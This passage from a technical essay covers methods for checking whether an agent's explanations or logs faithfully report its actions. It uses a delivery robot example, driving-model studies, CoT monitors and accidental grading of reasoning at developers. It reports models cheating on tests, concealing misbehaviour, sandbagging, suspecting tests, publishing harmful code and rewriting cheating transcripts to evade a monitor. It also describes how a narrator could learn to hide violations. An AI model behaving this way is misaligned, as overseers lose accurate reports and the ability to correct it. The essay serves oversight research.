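To test the stated reason as well, the engineer keeps the route fixed and changes the planner's state. One version of the planner crosses because it is late, and another crosses because its map is out of date. If both produce the entry "Crossed the closed area to save time", the narrator isn't reporting the reason. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, offer a way to automate part of this test. They have a language model explain a policy and convert its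 text into explicit rules that they can evaluate. The engineer could run a rule such as "cross if late" alongside the robot's planner on thousands of altered trips, without anyone having to interpret it.

A cruder check is to replace the planner's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) did this for methods that highlight the parts of an image a model relied on. It found that people judging by eye can favor methods whose pictures are compelling but not sensitive to the model. If the robot wanders at random and the narrator still writes "Took Mill Street around the closed area" in the log, the narrator isn't using the planner at all.

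Researchers run a similar test on language models by inserting a word that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the objection that this measures only whether the model is consistent with itself, since it doesn't show that the same internal computation produced both the answer and the explanation. This objection matters less for a separate narrator, because nobody expects its text to come from the planner's computation. The overseers only need to know that the text changes when the plan or its causes change.

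An engineer who compares the text with the planner's internal state should record that state before the narrator writes. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal activity, and warns that a probe applied after the model has explained itself may just recover the explanation. In the same study, reinforcement learning raised agreement between the stated and correct types of intervention from 0.378 to 0.474. The researchers don't take this as evidence that the text reflects the model's reasoning, because a model can learn to name the right category without basing its decision on it.

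### Changing the scene

Changing the scene can change both outputs. Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. Traces of a removed object can reveal that it was there, so they chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded cases where traces remained, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights.

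None of the new texts described the removed object as still present, which is encouraging. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a truck. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't give a rate for such mismatches, so it's unclear how common they are.

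Scoring text and path separately can make a model look better than it is. In Foutter and colleagues' 66 scenes with painted-in hazards, the model trained with the Pinocchio critic responded appropriately in its text in 12 scenes and in its path in 21, but gave a full response, with text and path matching, in only 5. If text and path had been independent, both would have been appropriate in about 4 scenes by chance. A full response also had to connect the action to the hazard, so the 5 and the 4 aren't strictly comparable, but the separate scores are clearly not much use for judging whether text and path are linked.

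For the robot, the engineer can block Mill Street or mark the pedestrian area as open. If the route changes and the log doesn't, the log isn't tracking the planner's choice. If both change, the narrator may be following the planner, or it may be working out from the scene what a sensible robot would do. To tell these apart, the engineer can give the narrator the new scene with the old route.

### Comparing stated and actual manoeuvres

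An agent can pass every test with altered inputs and still misdescribe its ordinary behavior. Manalu and colleagues therefore used unaltered scenes to compare the stated direction with the path's endpoint for AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models.

| Model and dataset | Text and path agreed | Share | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
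| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo results are consistent with tossing a coin, though cars that return to their lane after a nudge may explain part of this.

Alpamayo-1.5, which had extra reinforcement learning, was more sensitive than Alpamayo-R1 to the content of its text but no better at stating its own direction. AutoVLA stated its direction well but barely reacted when someone changed the decision in its text. This may be because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, which its text and its path can both follow without either depending on the other. Editing the text tests whether it influences the action, while comparing the text with the action on unaltered runs tests whether the text describes the action. A good result on one test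 doesn't predict a good result on the other.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same split with a different measure. ORION's statements about speed matched its actions between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard, even though the meaning of its text didn't influence its actions. Alpamayo-1.5 did follow its text, but its statements matched its actions only 13% of the time at medium distance from a stopped car. This was partly because the Alpamayo models often braked early and were already crawling while still generating text about the need to slow down.

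Reinforcement learning is only one possible cause of Alpamayo-1.5's greater sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues credit it, and Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as differing only in that final training stage, but the models also differ in other ways. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model card for Alpamayo-R1 under its later name, the earlier model was built on Cosmos-Reason and learned from 700,000 written explanations. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists a newer language backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, 3 million explanations, and more than a dozen public driving datasets that don't appear on the earlier card. Any of these changes could have made the model attend more closely to text. So could learning to follow typed navigation commands such as "turn left in 200m", which NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026)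 presents as new in version 1.5.

NVIDIA has released scripts for reinforcement learning on these models with user-chosen rewards, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. A researcher could train copies of one saved version with and without an agreement reward, then run the edit test and the direction test on each.

### Checking text against the path while the car drives

A comparison of text and path can also run continuously. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. Human annotators first judged whether each text was usable, meaning it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. One in three texts failed, usually because they described something that wasn't in the scene. Of the 100 usable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

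The researchers then tested automatic monitors on those 100 pairs. The simplest monitor converts the text and the path into labels from a fixed list and compares the labels. The others use a model to judge each pair. Giving the model the car's position relative to its lane helped a lot, because otherwise a car following a bend to the right looks as if it is moving right.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught, of 26 | Good pairs wrongly flagged, of 74 | Typical time per check |
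|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw path | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, path and lane | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, path and lane | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

With lane data, 84% of the alarms from Claude Opus 5.5 were correct, and it caught 81% of the mismatches. If only 2% of pairs were mismatched and the monitor made errors at the same rates, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. A monitor in a car must also be fast, since Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, which outputs a probability for each possible score and writes no text, is almost fast enough, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 good pairs. For a small open model, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches caught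 from 88% to 60%.

The delivery robot's log can wait until after the trip, so speed doesn't matter, and a program can compare the street names in an entry with the position log. But this check only covers what the entry says, so it can miss omissions. "Delivered on time, no incidents to report" would pass because it doesn't claim any manoeuvre that the robot failed to carry out. The operator also has to check that the entry mentions each notable event in the position log.

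### Telling concealment from ordinary inaccuracy

A narrator can fail every one of these tests without concealing anything. When Alpamayo-1.5 writes "left" and goes right, its text doesn't match its action, but "left" looks no more acceptable to an overseer than "right". None of the driving studies checked whether these mismatches occurred mainly when the model took disallowed actions.

Yu and colleagues come closest. Of the 9 unsafe paths among their 100 pairs, 7 contradicted the text, compared with 19 of the 91 safe paths. The selection of texts can account for much of this apparent tendency to describe safe driving while driving unsafely. The annotators had kept only texts that proposed a safe manoeuvre, which an unsafe path is likely to contradict whatever the cause. Yu and colleagues also tested one finished model, so they could not tell whether any reward had produced the pattern.

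Rarity is another innocent explanation. Cuts make up a small share of the robot's trips, and a narrator that has seen few examples of something may describe it badly. The test therefore needs a harmless action that is just as rare. Suppose the robot occasionally takes a riverside path, which is open to robots and which no monitor objects to. The engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the planner and collect trips with a cut, trips along the riverside path, and ordinary trips. The narrator must receive the route in every case. The two unusual actions should be equally common in its training examples and take about equally many words to describe.
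2. Have the narrator write an entry for each trip, and count how often a trusting reader would learn of the unusual action. Count false reports on ordinary trips too, since a narrator that mentions a cut every time would otherwise score perfectly.
3. Train the narrator on the monitor's approval. Train a second copy for the same number of steps with the monitor's scores shuffled among the entries, to show what further training does by itself.
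4. Have both copies write entries for the same trips, and count again.

With *C* for the share of cuts reported and *H* for the share of harmless riverside trips reported,

selective loss = (*C* before − *C* after) − (*H* before − *H* after)

The table shows four invented results.

| Cuts reported, before and after | Riverside trips reported, before and after | Selective loss | Likely explanation |
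|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 88% | 90%, 89% | 1 point | Training left the log informative |
| 90%, 40% | 90%, 42% | 2 points | The narrator became vaguer about all unusual routes |
| 90%, 40% | 90%, 87% | 47 points | The narrator learned to conceal cuts |
| 60%, 58% | 90%, 88% | 0 points | The narrator left out cuts before approval training, perhaps from copying couriers' logs |

A second comparison, with trips through the same pedestrian area on days when robots are allowed there, shows what the narrator has learned to avoid. If it still reports permitted crossings but leaves out forbidden ones, it is using the rule to decide what to omit. If it no longer reports either kind but still reports the riverside path, it has learned not to mention the area. In both cases the overseers aren't told about the cuts, but in the second the narrator may be unable to distinguish forbidden crossings from permitted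 ones.

The test needs a fair number of trips. If the four percentages vary independently, chance could move the selective loss by up to about 14 points in either direction with 200 trips of each kind, and by up to about 6 with 1,000. Simulation makes that many trips practical. Training runs also differ, so the engineer should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. The engineer should also leave at least one kind of violation, such as speeding past a school, out of the approval training to see whether the narrator stops mentioning it too.

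No published study appears to have run this comparison on an agent with a separate planner. The comparison would also work if the planner learns during the same training, provided the engineer stores the original trips and has the narrator describe those. Otherwise the planner may stop making the easy cuts, and the engineer could mistake a change in which cuts remain for a change in how honestly the narrator reports them.

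## Watching for decoupling during training and responding to it

A before-and-after comparison finds concealment only once the training run is over. The robot's operator can catch it earlier by repeating a smaller measurement during the run:

1. Before any reward touches the narration, save a checkpoint, meaning a copy of both components' weights, the narrator's prompt and any filters on its drafts.
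2. Audit a random sample of trips made with that checkpoint. Count the cuts and the share of them that the log reports.
3. At regular intervals during training, audit a new random sample and count both again.
4. Plot the rate of cuts beside the share reported.

The sample must be random, because trips the monitor flagged contain only cuts the narrator reported. Whoever judges the entries should not know which checkpoint wrote them.

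OpenAI made a simpler plot while training a coding agent, showing only how often a monitor detected cheating. It had two large spikes, which appeared when the agent discovered cheats that worked in nearly all the training environments. One line was enough because the monitor also had access to the agent's actions. If a monitor has access only to the robot's log, the plot needs the second line, which comes from audits.

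### Four combinations of rise and fall

The table starts from the frozen-planner example, with 100 cuts in 1,000 trips, and the narrator reported 90 of them. Here the planner may learn too. The later figures are invented.

| Rate of cuts | Share reported | Cuts in 1,000 trips | Alarms | Unreported cuts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | 50, with 94% reported | 47 | 3 | The planner improved and the log still works |
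| Falls | Falls | 50, with 60% reported | 30 | 20 | Unclear without a further test |
| Rises | Rises | 150, with 94% reported | 141 | 9 | The planner got worse and the log shows it |
| Rises | Falls | 150, with 30% reported | 45 | 105 | The planner got worse and the log hides it |

The best and worst rows have almost the same number of alarms. The third row has the most, but the response to it should be to change the planner, not the narrator. If the planner is frozen, the rate of cuts should stay flat, and any real change in it means the trips or the auditing methods have changed.

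When both lines fall, the narrator may have learned to leave out cuts, or the planner may have stopped making the ones that the narrator used to report. Running the current narrator on trips stored before training shows which happened. If it still reports 90% of the cuts in those trips, the narrator hasn't changed, and the lines fell because the planner now makes a different mix of cuts.

A falling share can also mean that the narrator does not yet report a new habit of the planner. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. A planner could similarly learn a shortcut that its narrator does not report, even without any reward for hiding it.

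Outside evaluators of language models face the same ambiguity but have no second line to check. One such evaluator, METR (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and sometimes concealed misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured because such overt misconduct suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out, METR said, would require deep access to the company's internal systems. The robot's operator has such access because it owns the position logs.

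### How many audits it takes

Only audited trips with a cut say anything about the share reported, so the share is expensive to measure when cuts are rare. Suppose the operator wants to notice a fall from 90% to 60%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of catching a real fall. If the narrator omits each cut independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* omissions among *n* audited cuts is

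P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *p* is 0.1 before the fall and 0.4 after it. The smallest sample that meets both conditions is 13 cuts, with an alarm at four or more omissions. That alarm goes off 3.4% of the time when nothing has changed and 83% of the time after the fall. The table also gives the requirements for a larger and a smaller fall.

| Fall in the share reported | Audited cuts needed | Alarm at | Random audits if 10% of trips have a cut | Random audits if 1% do |
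|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 30% | 5 | 3 omissions | 50 | 500 |
| 90% to 60% | 13 | 4 omissions | 130 | 1,300 |
| 90% to 80% | 78 | 13 omissions | 780 | 7,800 |

The last two columns are averages, so a batch of 130 audits has only slightly more than a 50% chance of containing at least 13 cuts. The operator would need about 175 audits to have a 90% chance of getting that many.

The calculation also assumes the starting share is known. If the saved narrator actually reported only 80% of cuts, the four-omission alarm would go off 25% of the time even if its reporting had not changed. This is a reason to use more audits for the first measurement than for later ones.

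Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely, with about a 29% chance of at least one over ten checks. Setting the alarm at seven omissions in a sample of 22 cuts lowers this to about 4%, and each check still has an 84% chance of detecting the fall. Keeping the smaller sample and auditing a second batch whenever the first raises an alarm would take less work.

OpenAI had a related problem measuring monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behavior from its reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which monitorability seemed to drop late in training. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the score was based largely on ordinary wrong answers that looked deliberate by chance. They now use 60% of the samples for each problem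 to decide whether the problem shows a real effect, and the rest to compute the score. They report no score if fewer than 10% of problems qualify, as happened in the late part of this run.

The robot's plot needs a similar rule, because successful training of the planner leaves fewer cuts to measure. The operator can print the number of audited cuts beside each point and leave a gap where there are too few. Splitting the audits also helps when someone looks for the district with the worst reporting. With 20 districts, 13 audited cuts in each and no real change in any of them, at least one district has about an even chance of reaching four omissions. A fresh sample from that district would show whether the problem is real.

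If the planner is frozen, the operator can avoid most of this auditing. The operator runs one large audit to identify a set of cuts, then has every later checkpoint of the narrator describe the same trips. Those trips must stay out of training, and the operator still needs occasional new audits in case the robot's work changes.

### Staged trips

Another easy way to collect cuts is to stage trips on which the planner is likely to cut through the closed area, for instance by sending the robot out late to an address just beyond it. If half of the staged trips produce a cut, 26 trips will provide the 13 needed.

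The weakness is that an agent may behave differently on staged trips. Language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of behavioral-testing transcripts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without writing so.

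Tests can also reveal a problem but understate how serious it is. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to publish harmful code on PyPI, the main source of Python packages. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had reported milder forms of this behavior in earlier system cards, the documents it releases with its models.

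A narrator that only writes log entries is unlikely to suspect a test. However, approval training may have taught it to stay silent about the streets and hours in its training trips but not about those in staged trips. The reporting rate would then be 90% on staged trips while it had fallen to 60% in the real log. Checking both from time to time would reveal the gap.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

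Two language model developers have made the best-documented attempts to detect and assess unwanted pressure on monitored text. Their models reason and act with the same weights, so the incidents can guide good practice but are not evidence about hybrid agents.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that automatic graders had seen the written reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. It had built a system to detect this and run it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written by a safety research group that saw an early draft of the disclosure, gives the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking as 1.5% of training samples. OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

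- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different prompts.
- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant it also repeated the training and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
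- It ran separate experiments in which training on graded reasoning did not noticeably change various properties of that reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that substantial damage was unlikely, and its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that training could remove rare statements without moving the average score. For example, a model might mention a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader might mark down only those. Such samples would be 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The reviewer argues that training runs are now so large that even a tiny share may amount to more training than most experiments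 on this question have used. That argument is weaker with the corrected figure, but it still holds if the run was large enough. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

The monitorability score also has limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored slightly better overall than GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with substantial drops on two tests. Researchers read the misjudged samples and concluded that much of both drops probably came from faulty grading. One result also rested on few cases of misconduct. OpenAI will leave both tests out of future cards until it fixes them. That is reasonable if the diagnosis is right, but if developers examine only the tests with worrying results, the tests they keep will tend to be reassuring ones.

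Anthropic's exposure was larger. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the exposure had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets. On a test in which a model must complete a hidden task without alerting a monitor, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning had risen from about 0% to 3.8%.

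Anthropic revised these figures in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's new estimates of the share as 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes them as lower bounds. Anthropic also admitted that it had more than once believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found others. In his summary, the company now thinks the leaks substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. According to a news story on Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

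Redwood Research argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the errors were easy to avoid. It speculates that a few hours of work would have revealed the main one and a couple of weeks would have produced a process to prevent most repeats. Its simplest suggestion is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, 100 examples will almost certainly include one. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. For small leaks, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in many stored episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

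The group also says that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on readable reasoning in its safety case, so the errors may not be typical of its safety work. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, shortly before OpenAI disclosed its own accident. Developers evidently need to test their reward code, whatever their intentions or reputation for carefulness.

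The robot's operator can run the same test by swapping the log entries of two trips and recomputing every score. If the swap changes a score that should depend only on the delivery, that score also depends on the log.

### Why a held-out check wears out

The plot is informative as long as nothing in training depends on it. Once the operator uses it to choose rewards or versions, some versions will pass because the audits can't detect what is wrong with them.

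An experiment in Anthropic's April report shows how quickly repeated attempts can defeat a check. The company took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to make them less noticeable. After one attempt, every kind of cheating still set off the monitor often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, it got about 40% of the kinds of cheating below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hostile because the company doesn't train against this monitor. But an engineer who adjusts the reward after reading each failed audit gives the training process similar feedback, though much more slowly.

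Passing an audit is weaker evidence of honesty after repeated failures, even if each redesign ignores the details of the last failure. Suppose the operator thinks honest reporting is equally likely to be easy or hard to restore. Each redesign has a 40% chance of restoring it if it is easy and a 2% chance if it is hard. In both cases, a redesign also has a 5% chance of hiding the problem from the audit. A redesign that passes on the first attempt then has an 81% probability of being honest. This falls to 48% if the first pass comes after five failures and 31% if it comes after ten, because each failure makes it more likely that honest reporting is hard to restore.

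Anthropic tries to slow this wear by keeping three sets of data apart, like the training, validation and test sets in machine learning. Its outermost checks, which include audits and monitoring of deployed models, serve as the test set. When they reveal a problem, engineers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare remedies. The data for the remedy come from a third source. The company says it also investigates the cause of subtler problems before choosing a remedy, and has left some alone because it had not understood them well enough. The outer checks still influence training because they determine which problems engineers work on, but much less than if engineers used them to score every candidate.

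The robot's operator could divide the audits by district. It would use trips from one district as examples for retraining and trips from a second to compare remedies, and leave those from a third unopened until it had chosen a remedy. A check based on a different instrument would stay useful longer, because learning where the position log is unreliable doesn't teach the narrator what a camera at the entrance to the pedestrian area can record.

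### Responding to a fall in reporting

Once a second batch of audits confirms the fall, the operator should stop whatever training signal is rewarding it. That includes customers' ratings of the messages they receive if the same weights also write the log. In small experiments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for admitting a kind of cheating in its output also removed the admission from its reasoning. If the robot is already in service, the operator can also bar it from the pedestrian area during the repair.

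The next step is to return to the saved checkpoint. Continuing to train the damaged narrator can work, as it did when Anwar and colleagues restored a monitor's accuracy, but it may leave habits that the audits don't cover. In a comparable case, according to Mowshowitz, a bug in the data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 taught an early version of the model to commit misconduct that it was only supposed to report. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behavior, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data.

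Going back to a checkpoint also means discarding the log entries written since then, or at least keeping them out of future training data. Redwood Research warns that language models trained on the outputs of earlier ones may inherit their unmonitorable reasoning, and a new narrator could inherit omissions in the same way. If the saved narrator was already evasive because it had learned from couriers' logs, returning to it undoes only the damage done after the checkpoint.

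The operator can then retrain the narrator on audited trips, using entries written from the position logs. The trips should include ordinary ones and harmless detours as well as cuts, so that the narrator doesn't learn to confess every time. Anthropic did something similar when early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive workarounds. Some of the new training tasks began after the misconduct had happened and taught the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the original job, because that reward could have encouraged a more covert version of the same behavior. For the same reason, the robot's narrator should get no approval reward during retraining.

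Deducting points for the omissions that audits catch, then continuing the run, may teach the narrator to avoid only the omissions an auditor can see, much as the original penalty taught it to avoid what the monitor could read. Suppose the planner makes 60 cuts through the main square and 40 through a covered arcade where the position signal fails, and the narrator reports half of each. A deduction could teach it to report every cut through the square. The share of cuts reported would then rise to 100% in the audit, but the true share would be 80%, or 60% if the narrator also learned that it loses no points for omitting the arcade cuts.

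This doesn't always happen. Cundy and Gleave's models could stay honest when the detector caught nearly every lie, but here the audits miss two cuts in five. Retraining on corrected entries also covers only the cuts that audits found, so it may not fix the arcade either. But a narrator that copies examples doesn't try out drafts and keep those that escape a deduction, so it has less opportunity to discover what the audits miss.

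The operator corrects the planner after this, for instance by closing the area on its map or removing the reward for the time saved. If the operator corrected the planner first, the cuts would become rare, leaving few on which to test the narrator. Stored trips can be used instead, but only if they include the planner's inputs and state as well as its routes.

The last step is to retest the narrator with a check that played no part in the repair, such as the camera at the entrance or the unopened district. If the narrator fails, the operator knows the repair didn't work but has used up the check. The next repair will need a new one, so it makes sense to set aside several before training begins.
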